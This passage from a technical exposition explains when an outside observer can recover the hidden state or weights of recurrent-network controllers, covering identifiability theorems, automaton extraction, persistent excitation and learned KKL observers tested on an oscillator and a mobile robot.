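Small changes to the network also show why the assumptions matter. If both units receive the reading with weight 1, they stay equal whenever they start equal, so the action is zero from both states whatever the readings are, and the two states cannot be told apart. Weights of 1 and −1 also leave them indistinguishable, because tanh is symmetric about zero and the effects of the two units again cancel.

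The widely used rectified linear unit, which outputs max(0, v) for an input v, lacks the independence property because doubling its input always doubles its output. For example, a controller could have the updates z₁(k+1) = max(0, z₁(k) + s(k)) and z₂(k+1) = max(0, z₂(k) + 2s(k)), with the action a = 2z₁ − z₂. If it starts from (p, 2p) with p ≥ 0, z₂ remains twice z₁, so the action is always zero and doesn't reveal p, even though the weights alone would pass Albertini and Sontag's two tests.

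Albertini and Dai Pra, in *Recurrent neural networks coupled with linear systems*, extend the result to a network that exchanges signals with a linear memory. Their form is close to that of Gu and colleagues but puts a one-step delay on the nonlinear units. They also find that when the linear and nonlinear parts do not interact and only their outputs are added, the whole is observable exactly when each part is observable on its own. This fails for two linear parts, as the two equally leaky cells at the beginning showed. If one of those cells were a tanh unit driven by the readings, the outsider could separate the two memories.

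### Gated networks

The gated recurrent unit (GRU) and the long short-term memory network (LSTM) are recurrent networks with gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes at every step to control how much memory it keeps. For one unit of a GRU,

z(k+1) = (1 − γ)z(k) + γc,

where γ is the gate and c is a proposed new value. If γ and c depended only on the reading, each step would multiply a copy's error by 1 − γ. A gate of 0.4 gives the familiar factor of 0.6. A gate of 0.01 leaves 37 per cent of the error after a hundred steps, and a gate of 1 removes the error at once. The copy's accuracy would then depend on when the network last overwrote its memory. In an actual GRU, γ and c also depend on z, so a wrong copy computes wrong gates and its error can grow at first.

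An LSTM keeps an internal cell value as well as an output, and an outside observer must estimate both. A gate controls how much of the cell value reaches the output. While this gate is closed, the action contains almost no information about the cell, so no correction based on the action can work until the gate opens.

The theorem of Albertini and Sontag does not cover gated networks such as LSTMs and GRUs, because gates multiply signals instead of adding them. Gokhale and colleagues leave LSTMs to future work. Ravasio and colleagues report that other researchers have designed observers for GRUs by restricting training to weights that make the network forget its starting state, but point out that this may exclude the weights that describe a system best. A mobile robot experiment described in a later section suggests that training can make a GRU contracting without such a restriction.

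### Randomised policies

Reinforcement learning often trains a controller that samples its actions from a distribution, so that it tries different behaviour. Gu and colleagues' training method does this. The effect of the randomness on a copy of the controller depends on where the randomness enters.

In their equations, the action does not feed back into z directly. If the network adds noise only to its final action, the noise affects the plant and therefore the next readings, but the copy receives the same readings and stays exact. Some networks also receive their own previous action as an input, in which case the outsider has to record the actions and feed them to the copy.

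Adding random noise to the controller's memory itself causes errors in an outsider's copy of it, as in the defence Umsonst and Sandberg proposed. An outsider who knows the random number generator and its seed can avoid these errors by reproducing the noise.

Noise in the action also makes corrections less reliable. Suppose the one-bit network's action is z plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the outsider uses the sign of a single action to judge which side the bit is on. The outsider will be wrong about 17 per cent of the time. Using the average of nine actions reduces this to about 0.2 per cent, provided the bit does not change during them.

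### Missed readings

Gaps in the outsider's record of the readings also cause errors in the copy, but these errors are limited in a contracting network. With z(k+1) = tanh(0.6z(k) + s(k)), a single reading that is wrong by 1 shifts the copy by at most 1, and at most about 0.006 of that error remains ten steps later. If every reading is wrong by up to 0.1, for example because the outsider interpolates between occasional samples, the copy's error settles at no more than 0.1/(1 − 0.6) = 0.25. Gokhale and colleagues prove a similar bound for an observer with a wrong parameter, whose error settles within a limit proportional to the parameter error divided by the contraction rate.

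The one-bit network has no such protection. If the outsider misses the one reading of −3 that flips the bit, the copy stays near 0.96 while the network moves to −0.96. The copy stays wrong unless a later reading is strong enough to set the bit again. With a = z, however, the next action is −0.80 and the copy predicts 0.96, so an outsider who also records the actions notices the error immediately.

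Estimating the hidden state is harder when the outsider never sees one sensor's readings, because those readings keep adding new errors to the estimate. Breukelman and Sandberg's observer cancels the effect of unseen readings, but it requires the controller's equations to be linear.

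## A recurrent network controller with unknown weights

An outsider without the weights cannot run a copy of the network or design an observer for it, so they have to build a model from the recorded readings and actions. Even a model that predicts every action correctly may store different numbers than the network does, as the rescaled version of the PI controller did in the example at the beginning.

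When a controller stores more than one number, a change of coordinates can also mix them. For a linear example, let

z₁(k+1) = 0.5z₁(k) + s(k),

z₂(k+1) = 0.8z₂(k) + s(k),

a(k) = z₁(k) + z₂(k).

Now store the sum and the difference of these numbers instead. In matrix form z′ = Tz with T = [1 1; 1 −1], and the matrices A, B and C become TAT⁻¹, TB and CT⁻¹:

z₁′(k+1) = 0.65z₁′(k) − 0.15z₂′(k) + 2s(k),

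z₂′(k+1) = −0.15z₁′(k) + 0.65z₂′(k),

a(k) = z₁′(k).

If both controllers start at zero and receive a reading of 1 followed by zeros, both produce the actions 2, 1.3, 0.89 and so on. At the second action, the original controller stores (0.5, 0.8) and the rewritten one stores (1.3, −0.3). Any other invertible T would work too, so infinitely many sets of hidden numbers fit the same record.

The change of coordinates preserves some properties. Both matrices have the eigenvalues 0.5 and 0.8, so an outsider can determine how fast the memory fades. The outsider can also determine the size of the minimal state, which is the fewest stored numbers that can produce the behaviour. A linear controller is minimal if it is observable and controllable, meaning that some sequence of readings can drive its memory from zero to any value. Any two minimal linear controllers with the same behaviour are related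 by exactly one matrix T.

### When behaviour determines the weights

A network of tanh units allows far fewer changes of coordinates. Take

z₁(k+1) = tanh(0.5z₁(k) + 0.3z₂(k) + s(k)),

z₂(k+1) = tanh(0.8z₂(k) + 2s(k)),

a(k) = z₁(k) + 2z₂(k).

Swap the units and reverse the sign of the one that was second, so that z₁′ = −z₂ and z₂′ = z₁. Because tanh(−v) = −tanh v, the result is again a tanh network:

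z₁′(k+1) = tanh(0.8z₁′(k) − 2s(k)),

z₂′(k+1) = tanh(−0.3z₁′(k) + 0.5z₂′(k) + s(k)),

a(k) = −2z₁′(k) + z₂′(k).

If both networks start at zero and receive a reading of 0.5, the original stores (0.46, 0.76) and the rewritten network stores (−0.76, 0.46). Both produce an action of 1.99, and all their later actions match. Doubling z₁ would not work, because a tanh unit cannot produce twice the output of another tanh unit for every input.

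Albertini and Sontag (1993), in *For Neural Networks, Function Determines Form*, studied recurrent networks, including those of the form dz/dt = −z + σ(Az + Bs) with a = Cz, where σ is the activation function. They proved that if two such networks start at zero and respond identically to every input, they generally have the same number of units and the same weights, except that the units may be in a different order and, if σ is odd like tanh, may have reversed signs.

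The theorem requires a smooth activation function σ with σ(0) = 0. At zero, its second derivative must also be zero, and its slope and at least one higher derivative must be nonzero. If the controller takes a single reading, every unit must receive it directly, and no two units may have input weights with the same absolute value. The linear controller with the same matrices A, B and C must also be minimal. Weights chosen at random meet the conditions on the weights with probability one.

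Albertini and Sontag explain the idea with a single unit, dz/dt = σ(bs) with a = cz. The action changes at the rate cσ(bs). If σ is linear, the outsider learns only the product cb, so b = 1 and c = 2 look the same as b = 2 and c = 1. If σ is tanh, the slope of cσ(bs) at s = 0 gives cb, and the third derivative there gives cb³. Dividing cb³ by cb gives b², which determines b and c except that both signs could be flipped together.

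*Identifiability of Discrete-Time Neural Networks*, by the same two authors, gives a similar result for networks that run in steps. It requires σ to be odd, to have infinitely many nonzero derivatives at zero, and to flatten out for large inputs, and every unit must feed the action directly. In the two-unit network, the first action after a reading s from a zero start is tanh(s) + 2tanh(2s). Trying every s gives the whole curve, which determines the weights into and out of each unit. A second reading then determines the connections between the units. With n units, 2ⁿn! networks behave identically, and their weights differ only in order and sign. There are 8 such networks for two units and about 10¹⁸⁸ for a hundred.

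In *Uniqueness of Weights for Recurrent Nets*, Albertini and Sontag drop the assumption that the network starts in the zero state. They show that if the networks are observable, the response from any one starting state determines both the weights and that starting state, up to the same swaps and sign changes. The hidden state is then almost fully recoverable. However, this requires returning the controller to the same state repeatedly and trying different readings each time, whereas a record of a controller at work contains a single run.

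The theorem also assumes that the outsider's model has the same form as the network. Defourneau and Petreczky (2019), in *Realization theory of recurrent neural networks and rational systems*, show that under mild assumptions a polynomial or rational system can reproduce the behaviour of a continuous-time recurrent network. For example, the one-unit network dz/dt = −z + tanh(z) + s with a = z has the same behaviour as

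dz/dt = −z + p + s,  dp/dt = (1 − p²)(−z + p + s),

provided p starts at tanh(z). This model contains no tanh and stores two numbers instead of one. An outsider who does not know the type of network cannot tell from the actions which of the two is inside.

### Where trained networks fall outside the theorem

Random weights almost never violate the conditions, but trained weights are not random. If two units have identical incoming weights, they always store the same number, and only the sum of their outgoing weights matters. Outgoing weights of 1 and 1 then have the same effect as 3 and −1, or as a single unit with a weight of 2. *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of their Identifiability* (2021) gives another case for networks without memory, in which a unit's outgoing weights are all zero, so its incoming weights can take any values without changing the output.

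Large networks can be much more redundant. *Learning reveals invisible structure in low-rank RNNs* (2026) studies recurrent networks whose connection matrix has low rank, meaning that all its rows are linear combinations of a few vectors. In many cases, the output of such a network depends on the weights only through a small set of quantities computed from them. Low rank can also violate the observability condition from the previous section, that no nonzero p satisfies both Ap = 0 and Cp = 0. With 100 units, a matrix A of rank 2 and one action, the condition involves at most three independent equations, so at least 97 independent directions in the memory have no effect on any action.

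The theorem does not apply to networks of other forms. Doubling a rectified linear unit's incoming weights from the readings and the other units, and halving its outgoing weights to those units and the action, doubles its stored number but leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. Any other positive factor works too. In the controllers that Gu and colleagues train, the stored state z enters all the equations linearly, and only the separate unit outputs w pass through the activation function. Replacing z by Tz, with any invertible T, and adjusting the matrices as in the linear example leaves every unit's input the same, so the numbers in z are as undetermined as those stored by a linear controller.

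Even when all the conditions hold, noise and limited data can make the weights hard to determine. In the single-unit example with tanh, a reading of 1 makes the action change at a rate of 1.52 if b = 1 and c = 2, and at a rate of 0.96 if b = 2 and c = 1. At a reading of 0.01, the two rates differ by only 0.000002, because tanh is almost a straight line near zero. An outsider who has only small readings and noisy data therefore faces nearly the same ambiguity as with a linear controller.

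A result on deeper networks is even further from a practical method. According to *Neural network identifiability for a family of sigmoidal nonlinearities* (2019), Charles Fefferman proved that the function computed by a suitable many-layered tanh network without memory determines the network's depth, layout and weights up to such symmetries. The proof recovers them by extending the function to complex inputs and locating its singularities, such as points where it becomes infinite. Sensors provide only real inputs, and a noisy record of those does not locate the singularities reliably.

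### Fitting a model and then observing it

An outsider who only needs to predict actions can fit a model with its own hidden state. They choose a type of model and a number of stored values, run it on the recorded readings, and adjust its weights until its actions match the recorded ones. They then test the model on data they did not use for fitting, and try a larger model if the predictions are poor. Once the fit is good, they can use the model in place of the known equations, either running it as a copy or adding a correction based on the controller's actions.

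For the linear example, the fit needs only a few numbers. Eliminating the hidden state from either version gives the same equation:

a(k+1) = 1.3a(k) − 0.4a(k−1) + 2s(k) − 1.3s(k−1).

An outsider who does not know the four coefficients can solve for them from the controller's actions in response to a single reading of 1, which are 2, 1.3, 0.89 and 0.637. The solution is sensitive to error. If the last action is recorded as 0.647, the same calculation gives eigenvalues of about 0.95 and 0.57 instead of 0.8 and 0.5. A longer record with varied readings reduces the error because it provides many more equations for the same four coefficients.

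A recurrent network can model a nonlinear controller. *Chaos-Free Networks are Stable Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) describes fitting such a model to several input-output sequences without estimating their unknown starting states. The method focuses on models with incremental input-to-state stability, which, like contraction, makes the effect of the starting state fade. Such a model cannot reproduce the one-bit network from the previous section, because it would eventually lose the stored bit.

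### A window of past signals as the state

The equation for the linear example also suggests a way to avoid fitting a hidden state at all. The next action depends only on the last two actions and the last two readings, so these can serve as the state. They contain more numbers than necessary. The pair

a(k),  q(k) = −0.4a(k−1) − 1.3s(k−1)

is enough, because a(k+1) = 1.3a(k) + q(k) + 2s(k). It is a minimal state in yet another set of coordinates, and the outsider can compute it directly from the record.

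Using a window of past outputs as a state is called delay embedding. Floris Takens proved in 1981 that this method works for typical smooth systems without inputs. If the state moves on a compact manifold (a bounded smooth surface without edges) of dimension n, then 2n + 1 successive values of a typical output determine the state. Suppose the hidden state is an angle that advances by a tenth of a turn per step, and the output is its cosine. One output fits both an angle and its negative, but two successive outputs are enough to tell them apart because the cosine changes differently from each. Jaroslav Stark later extended the theorem to systems driven by an input, such as a controller that receives readings.

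The outsider collects the last N readings and actions into one list and fits a function that predicts the next action from the list and the present reading. If the predictions are poor, they can lengthen this window. Zhang, Mattson and Wigren (2023), in *Observer-Feedback-Feedforward Controller Structures in Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same choice of how to represent past measurements for a controller that has to estimate a plant's state. The full history contains all the available information but grows without limit. A fixed window works only if a few recent measurements capture the state. A recurrent network instead compresses the history into its memory. *Data-driven discovery of dynamical models in biology* (2025) also describes recurrent networks as a flexible way of encoding time-delay coordinates.

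A window of recent inputs and outputs fails when the controller stores information for longer than the window lasts and its outputs don't reveal that information in the meantime. Suppose a controller multiplies each reading by a sign that it stored a thousand steps ago. After a hundred readings of zero, a 100-step window contains only zeros, and no function of it can predict the sign of the next nonzero action.

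### Extracting an automaton

Some controllers use their memory only to distinguish a few situations. An outsider can then describe the memory as a finite automaton, which has a fixed set of nodes and a rule for moving between them after each reading. For example, suppose the one-bit network z(k+1) = tanh(2z(k) + s(k)) only receives readings of −3, 0 or 3. An automaton with two nodes, "positive" and "negative", predicts the sign of z at every step, but not its exact value. A reading of 3 leads to the positive node, −3 leads to the negative node, and 0 leaves the node unchanged.

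Researchers have extracted automata from recurrent networks since the 1990s. The procedure is simple if they can read the network's hidden vectors. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) runs sequences of symbols through a network, treats each resulting hidden vector as a node, and follows where each symbol leads from there. Without access to the hidden vectors, an observer must infer the nodes from the network's behaviour. In 2018, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav published an influential method in which a learning algorithm queries the network with chosen sequences, proposes an automaton, and revises it when a counterexample turns up, meaning a sequence for which the automaton and the network give different outputs.

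An outsider who can only watch cannot ask such questions and needs a passive method, which works from a given set of examples. The Alergia algorithm first arranges all recorded histories in a tree, where histories with the same beginning share a branch. It then merges two nodes if the behaviour that follows them differs by no more than chance would explain. In the one-bit example, all histories whose last nonzero reading was 3 end up in one node, because the same actions follow them.

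Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested two passive methods on recurrent networks that they had trained on seven simulated tasks, such as finding the way through a maze, in which the sensors show only part of the situation. They treated the networks as black boxes and built automata only from records of the observations and actions. One method was Alergia. The other used a surrogate network whose memory has to choose among a fixed number of nodes at each step, trained to give the same actions as the original. The training ran ten times for each task. They estimated the original networks' performance from 512 simulated runs and computed the automata's performance exactly from the task's equations.

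The table below lists results for five of the tasks, with the number of nodes in brackets. Each figure is an average over the middle half of the ten runs, and higher values are better. The last two rows are probabilities of reaching the goal, and the others are expected rewards.

| Task | Original network | Alergia | Surrogate network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 8.86 | 8.52 (20) | 8.54 (3) |
| Rocks | −48.17 | −51.49 (6) | −48.70 (3) |
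| Network | −7.36 | −8.07 (5) | −7.70 (3) |
| Evade | 0.85 | 0.85 (4) | 0.84 (3) |
| Drone | 0.61 | 0.58 (5) | 0.58 (3) |

Three nodes were enough to preserve most of the performance, even in the drone task, which has 520,000 states. But an outsider can infer little about the original network's memory from the number of nodes. In the maze, automata with 3 and 20 nodes performed almost equally well, and the experimenter chooses the surrogate network's maximum number of nodes beforehand. The performance figures also measure success at the task, which two controllers can achieve with different actions.

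Hudák and colleagues found a larger performance loss when a single controller had to handle many variants of a task. In one family of 7,056 variants, the performance gap between the original network and its automaton grew as the network improved. A surrogate with continuous memory, trained the same way, performed about as well as the original, so the limit on the automaton's number of nodes caused the gap.

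If the network behaves like a finite automaton, Alergia finds the same automaton in the limit of unlimited data, except that the nodes may have different names. The PI controller has no such automaton, because its integral can take infinitely many values that all lead to different actions. A finite automaton also can't keep a count that has no upper limit, which is needed to check brackets nested to any depth. *Passive Model Learning of Visibly Deterministic Context-free Grammars* (Muškardin and Burgstaller, 2025) gives an example that accepts nested brackets such as (()) and rejects (). Its method learns a grammar, which can describe nesting, from the labelled examples.

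Real-valued sensors are another difficulty, because an outsider may never see exactly the same reading twice. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle, 2025) presents a passive method for networks with very large or infinite input sets. The method uses lattice automata, which can take real-valued vectors as inputs as well as symbols from a finite list.

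### Records from a feedback loop

All these methods depend on what the record contains, and a controller at work produces a rather uninformative one. Suppose the plant follows s(k+1) = 0.9s(k) + a(k) and the controller applies a(k) = −0.4s(k). The reading then halves at every step, for example from 8 to 4, 2 and 1, and the actions are −3.2, −1.6, −0.8 and −0.4. From the second action on, this different controller fits equally well:

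a(k) = −0.2s(k) − 0.1s(k−1).

The alternative controller stores the previous reading, while the true controller has no memory. The outsider cannot tell which is correct, because each reading in this record is half the previous one. But if a disturbance suddenly raises the reading from 0 to 1, the true controller responds with −0.4 and the alternative with −0.2.

Engineers call a signal persistently exciting of order N if it varies enough that no fixed weighted sum of N consecutive values is always zero. The decaying readings fail this test for N = 2, because s(k) − 0.5s(k−1) is always zero. *Dynamic Output-Feedback Controller Synthesis for Dissipativity and $H_2$ Performance* (2026) designs controllers for unknown linear plants. It uses data in place of a model, so it requires a known signal that is persistently exciting of a sufficiently large order. *Neural Identification of Feedback-Stabilized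 Nonlinear Systems* (2025) identifies a plant while a known controller keeps it stable, using a separate excitation signal in the loop. An outsider who may not interfere has to wait for disturbances to excite the loop.

The record also satisfies the plant's equation, a(k) = s(k+1) − 0.9s(k), so a fitting program might return that equation as the controller. The outsider can rule it out by allowing only present and past readings to affect the action, but this requires recording the signals fast enough to see whether the reading or the action came first.

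*Identifiability of a dissipative knowledge-dynamics model* (2026) shows how much parameter recovery can depend on the choice of input. It proves that all the parameters in a model of how students learn related concepts can be determined if the practice schedule includes rest periods and separate practice of each concept. Simulations recover the parameters to machine precision under such a schedule, but recovery breaks down with observational data, where nobody designed the schedule. The equivalent for a controller would be to vary one input reading at a time, with pauses in between, which is possible on a test bench but not while the controller is running a plant.

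For nonlinear controllers, even a varied record may miss whole regions of behaviour. A heating controller might switch itself off permanently if the temperature exceeds 90 degrees. A model with that rule and a model without it would fit a year of readings between 18 and 22 degrees equally well. Successful control makes this problem worse, as it does for the gains of the PI controller, and can also keep tanh units near zero, where their weights are hardest to separate.

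### What the outsider can claim

If an outsider's model predicts the controller's actions in a held-out part of the record, the model's state summarises the past well enough to predict actions in situations like the recorded ones. The outsider can also draw conclusions that don't depend on the coordinates used for that state. For example, they can estimate how quickly the effect of a reading fades, or judge that two different histories left the controller in the same condition because the model predicts the same responses after both. However, accurate predictions don't show that the network has a unit for each number in the model's state, or that those numbers mean the same thing as the network's units.

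An experiment by Zhang and colleagues illustrates that memories with similar content can look very different. They trained two kinds of controller on a simulated plant with ten states. One kind passed a ten-number estimate to the part that chose the action, and the other had an unstructured memory of 64 numbers. After training, they recorded these numbers while the controllers tracked 100 different targets, and used least squares to find the linear combination that best matched each plant state. The match was very close for both kinds of controller.

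The outsider could do the same with their own model if they had measurements of the plant's states, and might find that it also tracks those states. To translate the model's numbers into the network's 64 numbers, they would need recordings from inside the network.

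## An oscillator and a mobile robot: observers learned from data

Someone can train an observer without knowing a system's equations if they can record its hidden state and visible signals together for a while. The observer is a program that learns to compute the state from the signals and keeps doing so after the recording of the state stops. Most of the theory concerns plants, so x is the hidden state and the sensor reading s is the visible signal until the last part, which returns to controllers.

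### A filter and a map

The theory builds on the Kazantzis-Kravaris/Luenberger (KKL) observer, which dates from 1998. Let the plant follow

dx/dt = F(x),  s = h(x),

with no input from outside. The observer has two parts. One is a stable linear filter with state w, which takes in the readings:

dw/dt = Aw + Bs.

The other is a map that turns w into an estimate of x. Only the map is specific to the plant. The filter contains no copy of the plant's equations, and the designer can choose A and B almost freely.

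The filter's state is a weighted sum of past readings, in which older readings count exponentially less. Since nothing outside affects the plant, its present state x determines all its past readings, and so it also determines this sum. Let T(x) be the value of the sum when the plant's state is x. The function T satisfies

(∂T/∂x)F(x) = AT(x) + Bh(x).

The left side is the rate at which T(x) changes as the plant moves, and the right side is the rate at which the filter's equation would change it. Subtracting this equation from the filter's gives d(w − T(x))/dt = A(w − T(x)), so the difference between w and T(x) decays to zero from any starting value. If T never gives two states the same value, it has an inverse, and the estimate is x̂ = T⁻¹(w).

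For a linear plant with dx/dt = Fx and s = Hx, T is a matrix, and the equation becomes TF = AT + BH. This is a Sylvester equation, which standard software can solve. Take an oscillator with position x₁ and velocity x₂,

dx₁/dt = x₂,  dx₂/dt = −x₁,  s = x₁,

and two filters with decay rates 1 and 2:

dw₁/dt = −w₁ + s,  dw₂/dt = −2w₂ + s.

Trying w₁ = αx₁ + βx₂ in the first filter gives αx₂ − βx₁ on the left and (1 − α)x₁ − βx₂ on the right. These match for α = 1/2 and β = −1/2. The second filter works the same way, so the filters settle at

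w₁ = (x₁ − x₂)/2,  w₂ = (2x₁ − x₂)/5.

Solving for the state gives x₁ = 5w₂ − 2w₁ and x₂ = 5w₂ − 4w₁. The observer obtains the velocity from the position without differentiating it. If the oscillator starts at position 1 with zero velocity and both filters start at zero, the error in the velocity is 2e^(−t) − 2e^(−2t). It rises to 0.5, then falls below 0.02 by t = 5.

### How many filters are enough

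Now suppose the oscillator's stiffness is unknown. Treating it as a third state that never changes gives

dx₁/dt = x₂,  dx₂/dt = −x₃x₁,  dx₃/dt = 0.

A filter with decay rate λ then settles at w = (λx₁ − x₂)/(λ² + x₃), which is no longer linear in the state.

Three filters are not enough to determine the three unknowns. With decay rates λ = 1, 2 and 3, the states (1, 0, 1) and (0.9, −0.6, 2) both give filter values of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. A fourth filter with rate 4 gives 0.235 for the first state and 0.233 for the second. Four filters with different rates distinguish every pair of states in which the oscillator is moving, because two states give the same filter value only when λ solves a cubic equation, which has at most three solutions unless the states are the same. The gap between 0.235 and 0.233 is small, so although the map from states to filter values has an inverse, that inverse can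 be very sensitive to noise.

According to *Neural Luenberger state observer for nonautonomous nonlinear systems* (Woelk, Morris and Tang, 2026), the general theory requires 2n + 1 filter states per measured signal for a plant with n states, or n + 1 under a slightly stricter assumption.

Algebra gives T and its inverse in these examples, but it gives neither for most nonlinear plants. Even for a bioreactor with two states, the T that Woelk and colleagues derive contains an integral that has to be evaluated numerically. For a chemical reactor with six states, they call an analytical solution intractable. The alternative is to learn the inverse by running the filter on recorded readings, pairing each value of w with the state recorded at the same moment, and training a neural network, the decoder, to compute the state from w.

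### A recurrent network as the filter

Andrieu, Bernard and colleagues (2026), in *Provable State Estimation with Recurrent Models*, replace the linear filter with a recurrent network N:

dw/dt = κN(w, s),  x̂ = γ(w).

Here γ is the decoder, and the gain κ speeds up or slows down the whole network. An earlier existence proof for nonlinear filters required each unit to evolve independently of the others. The new proof allows units to influence each other, as they do in ordinary recurrent networks.

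The first condition is that N contract at a rate of at least 1, which the gain scales to at least κ. If κ is also more than twice the Lipschitz constant of F, a smooth map T exists, and w converges to T(x) at the same rate. Differences between the network's states then shrink faster than nearby states of the plant can move apart.

More conditions ensure that T has an inverse:

- The plant must be differentially observable of order ℓ. In this paper that means that the reading and its first ℓ derivatives determine x, so ℓ corresponds to m − 1 in the section on high-gain observers.
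- For p measured signals, w must contain at least p(ℓ + 1) numbers.
- In any given state of the network, different readings must change w at different rates.
- A rank condition must hold. Keep the reading constant, let the network settle, and linearise it there to obtain matrices A and B. The columns of [B AB … AˡB], where the last power is ℓ, must be linearly independent.

Two linear filters that both have a decay rate of 1 violate the rank condition, because they end up storing the same number, which isn't enough to determine both position and velocity. Andrieu and colleagues prove, however, that at any fixed reading, almost all weights of a single-layer network with one input satisfy the condition, provided the activation function is analytic and strictly increasing. They conjecture that the same is true of a much broader class of networks.

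### What a higher gain costs

With gain κ, the two linear filters for the oscillator of known stiffness, w₁ and w₂, settle close to x₁ − x₂/κ and x₁/2 − x₂/(4κ). At high gain, the velocity x₂ contributes only a small part of their values, so the decoder has to magnify it. The decoder computes x₂ = 5w₂ − 4w₁ at κ = 1, but x₂ = 40.1w₂ − 20.2w₁ at κ = 10. An error of 0.001 in w₂ therefore changes the velocity estimate by 0.005 at κ = 1 and by 0.04 at κ = 10.

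In general, the ith derivative of the reading appears in w at a scale of 1/κⁱ, so the decoder may magnify errors by a factor proportional to κ^ℓ. With an exact decoder, the error satisfies

‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ cκ^ℓe^(−κt)‖w(0) − T(x(0))‖.

Once κ is large enough, the exponential decay outweighs the growth of κ^ℓ. If ℓ = 3 and the other constants are 1, the bound at t = 1 is 1.3 for κ = 3, 0.045 for κ = 10 and 0.000016 for κ = 20. The designer can therefore raise κ until the error is as small as desired by any chosen time.

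Measurement noise changes this, as it does for high-gain observers, by adding a term that does not decay and is proportional to κ^ℓ times the size of the noise. For ℓ = 3, doubling the gain makes this term eight times larger. Andrieu and colleagues derive a highest useful gain of about κ = ln(1/μ)/t, where t is the time by which the estimate should settle and μ is the noise multiplied by the network's sensitivity to its input. For μ = 0.001 and t = 1, this gives κ ≈ 6.9, above which a higher gain mostly amplifies noise.

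The decoder is also harder to build at high gain. If w has m components and the required precision is E, a decoder with at most

C(κ^ℓ/E)ᵐ ln(κ^ℓ/E)

weights is enough. For ℓ = 3 and m = 4, doubling κ multiplies the main factor by 2¹² = 4,096. This is an upper limit, and a smaller network may do. The proof asks the decoder to be accurate throughout an m-dimensional ball, while the values T(x) that the plant can produce usually fill only a thin part of it.

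A real network runs in steps of length δ, as w(k+1) = w(k) + δκN(w(k), s(k)). The stepping adds an error proportional to κδ, which the decoder again magnifies by κ^ℓ. With ℓ = 3, doubling the gain κ therefore requires steps one sixteenth as long to keep the same accuracy.

These theorems all show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. Andrieu and colleagues say that enforcing the rank condition during training is difficult.

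### The oscillator with an unknown parameter

The first experiment is a simulation of a nonlinear oscillator:

dx₁/dt = x₂,  dx₂/dt = −x₁ + (x₃ − x₁² − x₂²)x₂,  dx₃/dt = 0,  s = x₁.

The observer has to estimate x₃, a positive constant. When x₁² + x₂² equals x₃, the term in brackets vanishes and the state moves around a circle of radius √x₃. Smaller oscillations grow toward this circle, and larger ones shrink toward it, so an observer that waits long enough can estimate x₃ from the amplitude. A faster estimate has to use the way the motion changes. At a turning point, where x₂ = 0, x₃ does not affect the acceleration and appears only in the third derivative of the position. Therefore ℓ = 3, and the theory requires at least four numbers in w.

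Andrieu and colleagues trained 144 observers, three for each combination of six gains κ from 0.5 to 20 and eight decoder widths from 32 to 4,096 units. For every width, the steady error fell as κ increased to about 2, then rose again. Wider decoders had smaller errors. With the widest decoder, a higher gain still made the estimate converge faster, but the steady error remained slightly larger at κ = 20.

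The rise fits the prediction that the decoder becomes harder to learn. With a perfect decoder and continuous time, the steady error would be zero at any sufficiently high gain. But the experiment does not distinguish a decoder that is too small from one that was poorly trained, and the errors from discretizing time also grow with κ.

The best gain, 2, is at or below the threshold set by the theory. The theorem guarantees T only for κ above twice the Lipschitz constant of F, and the oscillator's first equation alone makes that constant at least 1. Andrieu and colleagues note that their conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and that their trained models work at moderate gains.

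### The mobile robot

The second experiment uses a real service robot. The robot measures its movement with wheel encoders and inertial sensors, then adds up these movements to estimate its position relative to its starting point. Small measurement errors also add up, so the estimated position drifts. During data collection, the robot also located itself with a laser scanner and a map. The network learns to correct the movement measurements so that the summed path matches the laser positions. After training, it makes these corrections without the laser.

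The recordings cover about 27 km and 18 hours of driving on 14 floors of four buildings on two continents. One building, with 3.1 km of driving, served only for testing. Three times a second, the network receives nine numbers, including measured and commanded velocities and the differences between them, which indicate slipping wheels. It returns a three-number correction. The training objective compares paths over windows of 50 steps, about 17 seconds, because the drift is too small to see over much shorter windows and noise in the laser positions builds up over much longer ones.

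Andrieu and colleagues compared an ordinary GRU with a modified one that always contracts. Each had two layers of 128 hidden numbers. A layer of the modified network follows

w(k+1) = w(k) + δκ(−2.5w(k) + r·n),

where n is a proposed new value between −1 and 1 and r is a gate between 0 and 1, for each unit. During training, a limit on the size of the weight matrices keeps the decay term −2.5w dominant. The limit guarantees a contraction rate of at least 1.25, and the theory needs 1. Along all 26,888 validation steps, the measured rate in the first layer was never below 2.16.

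Both networks' estimates were much more accurate than the raw measurements. The contracting network was more accurate than the ordinary GRU and varied less across five training runs. Training had also made the ordinary GRU's hidden state stop depending on its starting value. In 20 trials, Andrieu and colleagues ran two copies of it from different hidden states on the same inputs, and the copies converged. They suggest that contraction emerges by itself in well-trained sequence models.

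One task is little evidence for such a general claim, and the training procedure is a simpler possible explanation. It cuts the recordings into 100-second pieces and resets the GRU's memory to zero at the start of each, whatever the robot was doing. A network therefore scores better if it recovers quickly from a wrong memory, and nothing rewards it for remembering anything for longer than 100 seconds. A task that required storing one bit for an hour would instead reward the network for retaining its memory.

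The contracting network's memory is very short. With δκ = 1/3, the limits on its weights imply that each step reduces a difference between two copies of the first layer to at most 58 per cent of its previous size. After ten steps, or 3.3 seconds, less than half a per cent of the original difference remains. This memory is long enough to detect a slipping wheel or a biased velocity sensor. But the robot's position depends on every movement since the start, so the program has to add up the movements outside the network.

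Andrieu and colleagues also tested the rank condition on the trained networks and found that it held for ℓ up to 4. Their test counts a direction as present if it is at least a millionth as strong as the strongest one, so a direction that passes may still be too weak for a decoder to use when there is noise. They kept κ = 1 throughout, so the robot experiment does not test how the error depends on the gain.

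### Plants with an input

The robot does not quite fit the theory because someone steers it. Its past readings also depend on past commands, so its present state alone does not determine them.

Woelk and colleagues treat plants of the form dx/dt = F(x) + G(x)a, where a is the known action. They keep the map T of the plant without input and add a term to the filter:

dw/dt = Aw + Bs + ω(w)a.

The action changes x at the rate G(x)a and therefore changes T(x) at the rate (∂T/∂x)G(x)a. The new term adds the same rate to dw/dt. In the linear oscillator with a force a added to dx₂/dt, this term is −a/2 for the first filter and −a/5 for the second. Without these terms, the observer would estimate a position of 0.5 and a velocity of −1.5 when a constant force of 1 holds the oscillator still at position 1.

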